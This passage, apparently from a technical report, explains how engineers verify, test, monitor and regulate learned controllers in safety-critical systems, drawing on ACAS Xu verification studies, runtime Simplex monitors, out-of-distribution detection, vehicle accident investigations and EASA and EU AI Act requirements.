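|---|---|---|
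| Distant and much slower intruder | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (lower is better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar conditions | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Four specific regions (one network each) | Consistent advisories, such as a strong right turn for a near intruder on the left | All proved |
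| Large vertical separation (one network) | Never a strong turn | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn (one network) | "Clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Refuted |

The last counterexample exposed unintended behaviour, since the network's advisory didn't match the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. They judged the 35 other refutations acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That may be reasonable, but they made the judgement after the networks had failed. An assessor should ask for a written reason whenever developers excuse a failure after the fact.

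Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so rounding errors could also make its proofs wrong. Katz and colleagues say that their checks on the rounding error increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

### Collisions in closed loop

All ten properties concern a single advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether following the advisories second after second prevents collisions. They made the problem easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards:

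1. Divide all the collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into about 1.27 million small sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
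4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which rules out that collision, or until the aircraft are beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres), which means that a path to the collision exists.

The search usually found a collision within a minute, and replaying the cases without rounding confirmed that the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. When it switched, the intruder was passing directly behind the aircraft, so the number representing its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the fault lies in how the designers represented the angle, and more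 training examples might not have fixed it.

The system was proved safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version that rounds its inputs to a grid. The original networks had a collision at 964 feet per second.

The networks may not have caused some of these collisions. Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the table, which might also have failed in one case. In that case, the system commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear.

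Still, the case shows that controlled data reduce unintended behaviour but do not eliminate it. Generated data can rule out unrecorded reasons and missing grid points, but a network only approximates its data, and a series of individually plausible advisories can end in a collision. More recent networks are also imperfect copies. The best designs in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reproduce at least 97 percent of two simplified tables, and a stored table has to supply the remaining answers.

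### Properties that nobody can write down

Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so "the intruder is ahead" can be written as a range of angles. The National Academies report points out that nobody knows how to specify which combinations of pixels in a camera image contain a car. Researchers therefore often prove a weaker property called local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular image cannot change the network's answer.

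A robust answer can still be wrong. A policy that brakes only when the dashboard light is on may be completely robust to small changes in every pixel, because switching the light on changes a few pixels by a large amount. A proof of this robustness would be valid even though the car would not brake for a pedestrian when the light is off.

If a network has only a few inputs and their meanings are clear, engineers can use verification to check directly for a suspected shortcut. In the earlier steering example, the target was *w* times the lane position plus (1 − *w*) times the route position. Engineers could give two copies of the network the same lane position but routes up to 2 metres apart, then try to prove that the two targets never differ by more than 0.1 metres. If *w* is 0.96, the largest difference is 0.08 metres and the proof succeeds. If *w* is 0.9, the difference can reach 0.2 metres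 and the verifier returns a counterexample. However, engineers must already suspect that the route affects the target before they can design this check. Katz and colleagues describe a similar two-copy check for small changes to all inputs. They could complete it only on small networks because using two copies doubles the number of neurons.

Size is an even greater obstacle for vision-language-action models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say that directly verifying large pretrained models faces severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend proving properties of smaller components and of the interfaces between them. They also warn that a proved property of a model gives practical assurance only if someone connects it to a requirement of the whole system, the step Bak and Tran found missing for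 ACAS Xu.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verification programs on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13. α,β-CROWN won both times. Like the hand calculation above, it calculates bounds and splits cases when they are too loose, but it runs on graphics processors and has better ways to tighten the bounds. The problems now include image classifiers as well as the ACAS Xu networks. Both reports still call neural network verification an open problem.

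Users should check whether a tool's answers are definite or probabilistic. NNV, one of the competition's entrants, has a method that scales better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Definite answers can also be wrong, and the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer but deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

Rounding causes persistent problems. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so one tool could in principle prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly inside the stated region. If its output meets the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample can no longer overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that results very close to the limit can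 still depend on the software that runs the network. Engineers should therefore prove properties with some margin and check that the margin exceeds the rounding differences on the hardware they will use.

The competition's specification format also changed in 2026 and can now describe several networks in one property. This should make checks like the two-copy test easier to state.

### What a failure-free test proves

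When developers cannot obtain a proof, they estimate how often the controller fails. A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes from which inputs it receives. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines the failure probability as the probability of receiving an input that the network gets wrong. If such inputs become more common, the failure rate rises even though the network has not changed.

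Suppose a controller fails with probability *p* each time it has to act. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. It takes 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would need about 47,000 trials.

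Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours would require about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many. Simulation is faster, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in real flight.

Random simulations can give a correct bound on the failure rate and still miss a dangerous situation. Bak and Tran ran random simulations of the ACAS Xu networks in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, so about 93 percent of batches would contain none. A batch with no collisions supports a rate below two in a million, which is correct, since the actual rate was about one in 20 million. But in 150 million of these simulations, there was no collision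 with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

### When the bound becomes invalid

The 3/*n* bound requires test cases drawn at random from the conditions of use. If the test data and the training data lack the same conditions, the bound can be far too low. Suppose a controller always fails on a wet road at sunset, which accounts for one in every 1,000 occasions when it must act, and neither dataset contains that condition. If the controller passes all of 30,000 test cases, the bound is one in 10,000, but the real failure rate is at least ten times as high. If it passes all of three million cases drawn in the same way, the bound is one in a million, which is too low by a factor of at least 1,000.

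A random sample of 30,000 cases would contain about 30 with this condition on average, so it would almost certainly include at least one. Developers cannot tell from the calculation that the sample was not random, so they need separate evidence about how they collected the test data, including the coverage checks described earlier.

Retraining also invalidates the bound, because the earlier trials tested different weights. The new weights may fix one failure and introduce another. In the driving experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, changing only the random seed could greatly affect the success rate.

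Testing several versions of a controller also raises the chance that an unreliable one passes. A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If developers train 20 equally unreliable versions and test each separately, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions the developers tested, as well as the result for the one they submitted. Formal proofs do not carry over to new weights either, but a computer can rerun them, often within hours or days.

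### From image accuracy to system risk

Pai shows how to relate a network's accuracy to the risk of the whole system. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A network looks for the sign in each of 12 successive camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six.

The calculation starts with the harm that a failure of the warning could cause. The safety assessment rates such a failure as minor because the pilot is the main safeguard, and therefore permits it at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and so requires the detection component to miss a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

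The component misses a sign if the network fails on at least seven of the 12 images. If each image has the same chance *m* of a miss and the images are independent, the probability of this is the sum, for *k* from 7 to 12, of

C(12, *k*) × *m*ᵏ × (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* images the network misses. At *m* = 0.124, the result is 2 in 10,000, exactly the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the result to about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses one image in ten could thus be good enough for this system.

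The same formula would implausibly allow a network that misses 2 percent of images to meet a target of one missed sign in a billion. It assumes that successive images are independent, but they show the same sign in the same light, so whatever hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next.

Suppose the network misses every image in one approach out of 100 because of glare, and 9 percent of images in the other approaches. Its overall miss rate is 9.9 percent, which meets Pai's requirement for single images. But the system misses the sign in about one approach out of 100, or 50 times as often as permitted. A shortcut could have the same effect as the glare, since the errors it causes also cluster.

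Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He argues that the formula is still suitable for setting requirements, as long as engineers verify the finished component on realistic sequences of images. This is reasonable only if they directly test whether the component meets the requirement for missed signs, because the component in the glare example meets the requirement for single images. His figures also leave out false alarms, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic.

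The amount of test data the engineers need depends on which requirement they are checking. To estimate the miss rate for single images to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error, Pai calculates that they need 26,393 independent images. Twelve images of the same approach are not independent, so they do not count as 12 toward that total. For the requirement on missed signs, the engineers need 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, by the 3/*n* rule, at airports and in weather representative of actual use.

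## Limiting and investigating failures in operation

A controller can pass every test and proof and still go into service with an unintended rule. Engineers therefore also limit what the learned part can do by itself. A common design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces back to efforts to try out new controllers safely on critical equipment. It has three parts:

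- a high-performance controller, here the learned one, which has no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller, or fallback, that is simple enough to verify
- a run-time monitor that decides which of the two controls the system

The monitor accepts only inputs within the conditions the controller was built for, and only commands from which the fallback can still recover.

### One control cycle

Suppose a driverless delivery vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second towards a parked lorry 14 metres ahead. It chooses an action ten times a second. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond.

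1. The monitor checks the inputs. The camera image is recent, its brightness is within the ODD, and a laser scanner gives the distance to the lorry.
2. The learned controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s².
3. The monitor calculates what would happen if the vehicle obeyed and the fallback then took over. The vehicle would travel 1.01 metres during this cycle, 2.04 metres before the brakes responded and 10.40 metres while braking, or 13.45 metres in all.
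4. This is less than 14 metres, so the monitor allows the command and logs its decision.

In the next cycle, the lorry is 12.99 metres away. If the learned controller proposes the same acceleration again, the total comes to 13.93 metres. The monitor rejects the command, the fallback brakes, and the vehicle stops about half a metre from the lorry. This check works whatever rule the learned controller follows, so it would also stop the vehicle if the controller had learned to brake only when a dashboard light is on.

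A fallback controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. Engineers usually have to estimate this region, and a cautious estimate makes the monitor intervene more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), uses several fallback controllers and works out the safe region for the current context during operation. They report that this kept a mobile robot safe both under injected faults and when a behaviour-cloned policy was driving. A safety filter instead adjusts unsafe commands without handing over control, but it has to solve an optimisation problem while the system runs and can cause chattering (rapid switching back and forth).

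Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what they should specify for each condition they monitor. The delivery vehicle might have this entry for its camera:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The image is sharp enough to show a pedestrian at 40 metres |
| Signal and update rate | A measure of blur, ten times a second |
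| Threshold | Too much blur in three successive images |
| Response and deadline | Slow to 3 metres per second within two seconds |
| Who resolves the event | A remote operator, who must approve a return to normal speed |

The deadline matters because an alarm is useless once the vehicle can no longer stop. Monitors can also fail, for instance because of old data or a lost connection, so the design must specify what happens when they do. The paper also recommends watching for gradual decline. If the fallback intervenes twice as often this month as last month, something has changed, even if no single intervention was worrying.

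An envelope protects only against the harms its designers chose to check for. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), run-time filters for driving focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is possible, not on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. In the junction test by Gao and colleagues, a boundary check might have caught the cars that ran off the road, but not those that stalled or never took the turn.

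### Missed alarms and false alarms

The braking check uses simple physics, but many monitors compare an uncertain score with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous situations but also raises more false alarms.

Suppose a fleet meets a million situations in which the learned controller must act, and its action would be dangerous in 100 of them. Half of the dangerous actions that go undetected lead to a collision. An alarm triggers a fallback that brakes hard, and one false alarm in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision.

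| Setting | Dangers caught | False alarms | Collisions from missed dangers | Collisions from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 80 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Medium threshold | 95 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Low threshold | 99 | 50,000 | 0.5 | 50 |

The most sensitive setting is the worst, with about 50 collisions compared with 11 for the least sensitive. But if the fallback slowed the vehicle gently, so that only one false alarm in 100,000 caused a collision, the most sensitive setting would be the best. The totals would be about 10, 2.6 and 1, from the least to the most sensitive setting. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold and the fallback together. The calculation assumes that the alarm comes early enough for gentle slowing to prevent the collision.

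Even at the high threshold, only about 7 percent of alarms are real. An operator who has to respond to each one may stop taking them seriously.

### Out-of-distribution detection

Many monitors are also designed to recognise inputs that the learned controller was not trained for, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. One method measures how far a new input lies from the training examples and raises an alarm above a set distance. Another uses the network's confidence score for its output.

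Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review detection methods from a safety engineering viewpoint. Their example is a network that reads European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it but appears in few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign even though the training data included it.

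The review divides detectors into filters, which are part of the network, and wrappers, which are separate algorithms. A filter needs less computation, but its performance depends closely on the network's. A wrapper gives a more independent judgement and can also look for familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should also avoid obstacles under black ones, but a neural network is often highly uncertain under black ceilings, and a monitor that relied on this uncertainty would stop the robot unnecessarily. The opposite error occurs when an object has a new meaning but a familiar shape or texture. Such inputs are still much harder to detect than obviously strange ones.

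The evidence for particular methods is also limited. One comparison cited in the review found that no scoring method was best across all datasets and models. Another tested 20 detection algorithms and found that wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced their performance. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give its worst-case time, although a detector that sometimes needs 0.15 seconds would be too slow for the delivery vehicle's 0.1-second cycle. The review recommends measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. It does not combine the published results into an overall detection rate, and the tests vary so much that a single figure would probably mean little.

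### When a shortcut fails on familiar inputs

OOD detection can miss failures caused by shortcuts when the scene resembles the training data. For example, the policy that brakes only when the dashboard brake light is on will not brake for a pedestrian if the light is off. The training recordings contain the same scene just before the driver brakes, so nothing unusual in it would trigger an alarm. The scene becomes unusual only when the car is closer to the pedestrian than the human drivers ever were at that speed, and by then it may be too late to stop.

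Other shortcuts fail on a new combination of familiar values. In the earlier steering example, the lane position *x* and the route position *r* agreed throughout training. Suppose each varied with a standard deviation of about 1 metre, while the difference between them had a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. In operation, *x* is 0 and *r* is 1.75 metres. Each value is ordinary on its own, but their difference is 17.5 standard deviations from its usual value of zero.

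Some detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for such correlations and would easily catch this case. Camera images are harder because the two cues may be spread over thousands of features, and a change in their relationship may hardly affect the overall distance. If engineers already suspect a cue, they should directly monitor its relationship to the other cues.

### Safety nets

When a controller has few enough possible inputs, engineers can check all of them in advance and store corrections. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They trained networks to reproduce a table of correct advisories, ran them on every grid point in the table and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the combined system, called a safety net, rounds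 the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the network only if that point has no stored correction.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (calculated) | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers say that a system using only tables would need at least 4 GiB of memory, whereas recent flight computers have 512 MB. A less accurate network would make the safety net larger but no less correct, because the stored answers compensate for every error the network makes.

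The guarantee applies only at the grid points. The turn system has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. Other researchers had proved agreement over continuous regions for an earlier safety net, though for a narrower set of conditions. The turn system in the new study also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full specification could require about 10,000 times as many states per network.

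A safety net also reproduces any mistake in the table, such as the one that may have caused one of Bak and Tran's collisions. Nobody could build such a table for camera images.

### Where trust should rest

Safety engineers disagree about how much to rely on learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want the field to move from "safe AI" back to "safe use of AI". They would treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside during operation, because they think trying to make the network itself trustworthy usually gives little credible assurance.

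*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) takes a similar view of nuclear plants. Bye describes a learned controller that regulated the level in a chemical-industry tank where a classic controller could not be used. If engineers confine such a controller to limited inputs and outputs, they can test it for that use. Back-up safety systems handle the consequences if it fails, so the safety claim can rest on those systems. Bye also asks whether hidden links could undermine the confinement. For example, the controller and the back-up might share a faulty level sensor.

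EASA asks for assurance of the learning itself, through evidence about the data, the training and the trained network. One objective is a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. But as Christensen and colleagues point out, EASA acknowledges that the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks. Learning assurance can also miss a cue that nobody suspected.

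Guards have a different weakness, because a simple sensor such as a laser scanner can measure the distance to a lorry but can't read a sign or tell that a child is about to run into the road. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may need AI for perception, and want that AI to be different from the AI the guard checks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls it reasonable to keep machine learning out of guards, because a guard needs more assurance than the learned sensor whose output it uses. Engineers probably can't follow that advice for tasks such as reading signs.

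A learned guard may also share the controller's mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such correlated faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces them. Suppose a controller fails in one of every 10,000 situations and its guard misses 1 percent of those failures. Both then fail in one situation per million. But suppose both learned the same shortcut from the same data, and that shortcut causes a tenth of the controller's failures. If the guard misses all of those and 1 percent of the rest, it misses 10.9 percent in total, and both fail in about 11 situations per million.

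Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is stronger where a conventional sensor can measure the danger and a safe fallback exists. The guard then protects against unintended rules that nobody has found. Some systems, such as those for sepsis treatment, meet neither condition. Withholding a drug can be as dangerous as giving too much, so a dose limit prevents only some of the harm, and safety depends much more on the data, the training and the doctor's judgement. Even with a good guard, a better-trained controller triggers fewer emergency stops. Safety nets combine the two approaches, since the stored answers act as an external check and the exhaustive comparison provides evidence for several of EASA's learning objectives.

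### Investigating a failure

After a failure, investigators need to find out whether the training data caused it before anyone retrains the controller. Until they know, the operator should restrict or suspend the system in similar conditions.

1. Preserve the logs. Copy the raw sensor data, the learned controller's proposals, the monitor's decisions and the exact versions of the software and weights before the system overwrites anything.
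2. Replay the recorded inputs through the same weights. A fixed network should give nearly the same output. If it does not, look for a fault in timing, hardware or software versions first.
3. Find the stage that failed. The perception network may have missed an object, or it may have been right and a hand-written planning rule wrong. The monitor may also have had a poor threshold.
4. Vary the suspected cue while keeping the correct action the same, as in the cue-change tests, and let the controller act in closed loop in a simulator.
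5. Trace the behaviour to the data. Count the examples in which the cue appears without its usual action, and check their labels and sources.
6. Correct the data and retrain with several random seeds. Also retrain on the old data with new seeds, for comparison.
7. Repeat all the earlier tests, and add variants of the failed scene that the developers did not use in the repair.

The comparison in step 6 shows whether a new seed alone could have fixed the failure. If three of five networks trained on the old data also pass the replayed incident, the repaired network's pass is little evidence that the new data helped. In step 7, the average score can hide new faults. If the new version fixes the incident but fails 12 of 2,000 scenes that the old one passed, someone has to explain those 12 failures before release. According to Hodge and colleagues, a change in operating conditions may also require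 engineers to retrain the OOD detector and update the ODD and the safety case.

### The Uber test vehicle, 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 43 mph. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

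When the system finally recognised the danger, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to reduce false alarms. At 43 mph, a car covers about 19 metres in that time. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, which removed an independent safeguard. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management.

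The changing labels could reflect a gap in the training data, but the NTSB's findings do not establish this. They do show three design faults that retraining the classifier would not have fixed: the flawed path prediction, the delay and the missing back-up.

### The Cruise collision with a bus, 2023

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at low speed, injuring nobody. Cruise explained that its car had seen both sections of the bus and recognised that it could bend. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. The software kept using the front section's expected path to predict how the rear section would move, so the car braked too late. Cruise updated the software within days and recalled 300 vehicles.

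This account describes a prediction error and gives no indication that articulated buses were missing from the training data. It is also not evidence of a learned shortcut, because it does not specify whether a trained model or a hand-written rule made the prediction. An OOD detector might well have classified a city bus directly ahead as familiar. A guard that used only the measured distance to the bus, like the one in the delivery vehicle, would have had a better chance of braking in time.

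### Waymo and stopped school buses

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car going around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. US law requires drivers to stop in this situation. Waymo said that its car had approached from an angle at which it could not see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October.

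The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. The district said several had happened after Waymo told it about a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in just over 3,000 vehicles in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

The recall shows that the driving software behaved wrongly, but not that the training data was at fault. The hidden lights could explain the Atlanta case, though not necessarily the ones in Austin. Investigators could replay each case and vary the car's angle of approach, the visibility of the lights and stop sign, and the movement of other traffic. If the car passed the bus only when the lights were hidden, the likely problem would be the sensors' view or the planning rules. If it also passed when the lights were visible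 but other cars were moving, it might have learned to follow traffic. The training data would then need more scenes in which other drivers wrongly pass the bus and the correct action is to stop.

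## Judging a controller for approval in regulated industries

Unlike an accident investigator, an assessor has to judge a controller before it has failed, mostly from evidence its developer selected. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities have applicants describe the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring before discussing a detailed route to approval.

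### The assessor's questions

1. What is the controller for, and what must nobody use it for? The answer should include indirect effects. In CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators describe a system that only identifies turbine maintenance a plant could skip. Less maintenance could cause more turbine trips, and so more reactor shutdowns and more strain on the reactor's safety systems, which the AI never touches.
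2. Where will it work? The regulators warn against reusing a model in a new setting without checking the differences. A camera system that learned to detect fires in an auxiliary building may look ready for a safety-related equipment room, but the conditions there may differ from those in its training data. The assessor should therefore compare the proposed operational design domain with the places the data came from.
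3. Where did the data come from, and what do they cover? EASA's version of this question covers how developers selected, labelled and protected the datasets. An assessor can pick examples at random and ask for the history of each. If the developer can trace all of 30, fewer than about 10 percent of the dataset is probably untraceable, so a strict traceability requirement needs a larger sample.
4. What evidence is there against unintended behaviour? It should cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The assessor should ask which cues the developers suspected, how they tested each one and how many versions of the controller they tried. Developers who report no failures have probably not searched very hard.
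5. What happens when the controller is wrong? If the fallback is a person, the assessor needs to know how that person will notice the problem, take control and later hand it back. The nuclear regulators point out that people who supervise a usually reliable system may stop monitoring it.
6. Who will notice if it gets worse? In data drift, the operating data stop resembling the training data, for example after an airport repaints its markings. In model drift, the relationship that the model learned changes, as when worn brakes slow a vehicle less for the same command. The developer should name a measurement for each, a limit and a person who must act on it.
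7. What may the developer change without a new assessment? Retraining can introduce new faults, so the approval should identify the exact weights it covers.

The review effort should depend on how much people rely on the output. EASA suggests that a software tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The authority also has to decide which evidence it can review itself and which needs an outside specialist.

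### A short safety case and its weak point

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless baggage tractor at an airport. A trained network detects people in camera images, and a hand-written rule brakes for them. The company requires that the tractor fail to stop for a person in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters. It makes this argument:

1. The network misses at most 1 person in 1,000. In 6,000 test encounters it missed one, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.8 in 1,000.
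2. The test encounters represent the people the tractor will meet. The company recorded them at random times over a year at the same airport.
3. The network responds to people and not to something that accompanies them. Changing the background, the weather and the time of day did not reduce detection.
4. When the network misses someone, a laser scanner stops the tractor in 99 of 100 cases.
5. The first and fourth claims together give at most 1 failure in 100,000 encounters.

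An assessor who reads the collection log finds that, for privacy reasons, the team recorded only in areas closed to passengers. Everyone there wore a high-visibility vest, as the airport requires. The tractor's route also crosses a path that passengers use.

The second claim is therefore false, and the third is unsupported for the most important cue, because the network may have learned to detect vests. The test result is still correct for people who wear them. If 1 in 200 encounters involves someone without a vest and the network misses all of them, its miss rate could be as high as 5.8 in 1,000. With the scanner, the tractor could then fail to stop in 5.8 of 100,000 encounters, nearly six times the limit. Testing another 60,000 encounters with people in vests would make the first claim look stronger but would not fix the argument.

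The company could keep the tractor off the passenger path, although a worker's coat might still cover a vest. It could install a better scanner, which would have to miss no more than about 1 in 580 of the people the network misses. It could also stage encounters with people who wear no vest. About 75 such encounters without a miss would show that the network misses fewer than about 4 percent of these people, which is just enough to restore the first claim. This would take far fewer encounters than the original 6,000, but the company would first have to notice that the network may depend on the vests.

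### Aviation: proposals with a ceiling on risk

Binding airworthiness rules already apply to any aircraft system, including a learned one, but they do not yet set requirements for training data. EASA proposed such requirements in November 2025 in NPA 2025-07, which covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or act under human oversight (Level 2). The proposal includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

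In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA explains that the concept paper's data requirements include representative data, traceable sources and independent datasets. EASA would at first limit how critical a learned system's function could be, and would not allow the system to keep learning in operation. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

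None of this is in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will fit the general requirements into the rules for each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave its date as 2026. The work will be extensive because EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend.

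In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 ("advanced automation"), where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is draft guidance, so an applicant can use it to prepare but cannot yet claim compliance with it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for such settings. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude nearly every neural network in this field. It might even exclude the collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues checked at every grid point, because people cannot follow those networks' reasoning even though they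 can verify the answers.

ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard meant to supply the detailed engineering steps, is also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that had received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and was due in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* now gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

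The draft covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service. It also applies only up to development assurance level C, for functions whose failure would have major but not fatal effects, and so excludes levels A and B, for failures that could kill people. Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning, so the first issue could in principle cover a cloned policy at level C or below. Reinforcement learning is left for a later issue, and EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps for June 2027.

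The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, not a rule. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in 2026 to align their approval processes for advanced technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems. The announced commitments do not include specific requirements for training data.

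### How the EU AI Act reaches an aircraft

The AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 amends the basic EU aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA therefore presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Articles 10 and 15. Road vehicles have a similar arrangement, but the Act as adopted in 2024 applies the requirements directly to many medical devices.

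Article 10 requires developers to document where their data came from, how they prepared and labelled it, and what they assumed it would represent. They must look for gaps and for biases that could affect health or safety. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also suit the setting where the system will work.

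These duties would help an assessor notice that passengers are missing from the tractor's data. They are less suited to finding a shortcut in representative data. If the tractor stayed in staff areas, a dataset in which everyone wears a vest would be representative, but a network that detects only vests could still miss a worker whose vest is covered. The duty to look for biases could include this case, but the Article does not require a test of whether the network detects the person or only the vest.

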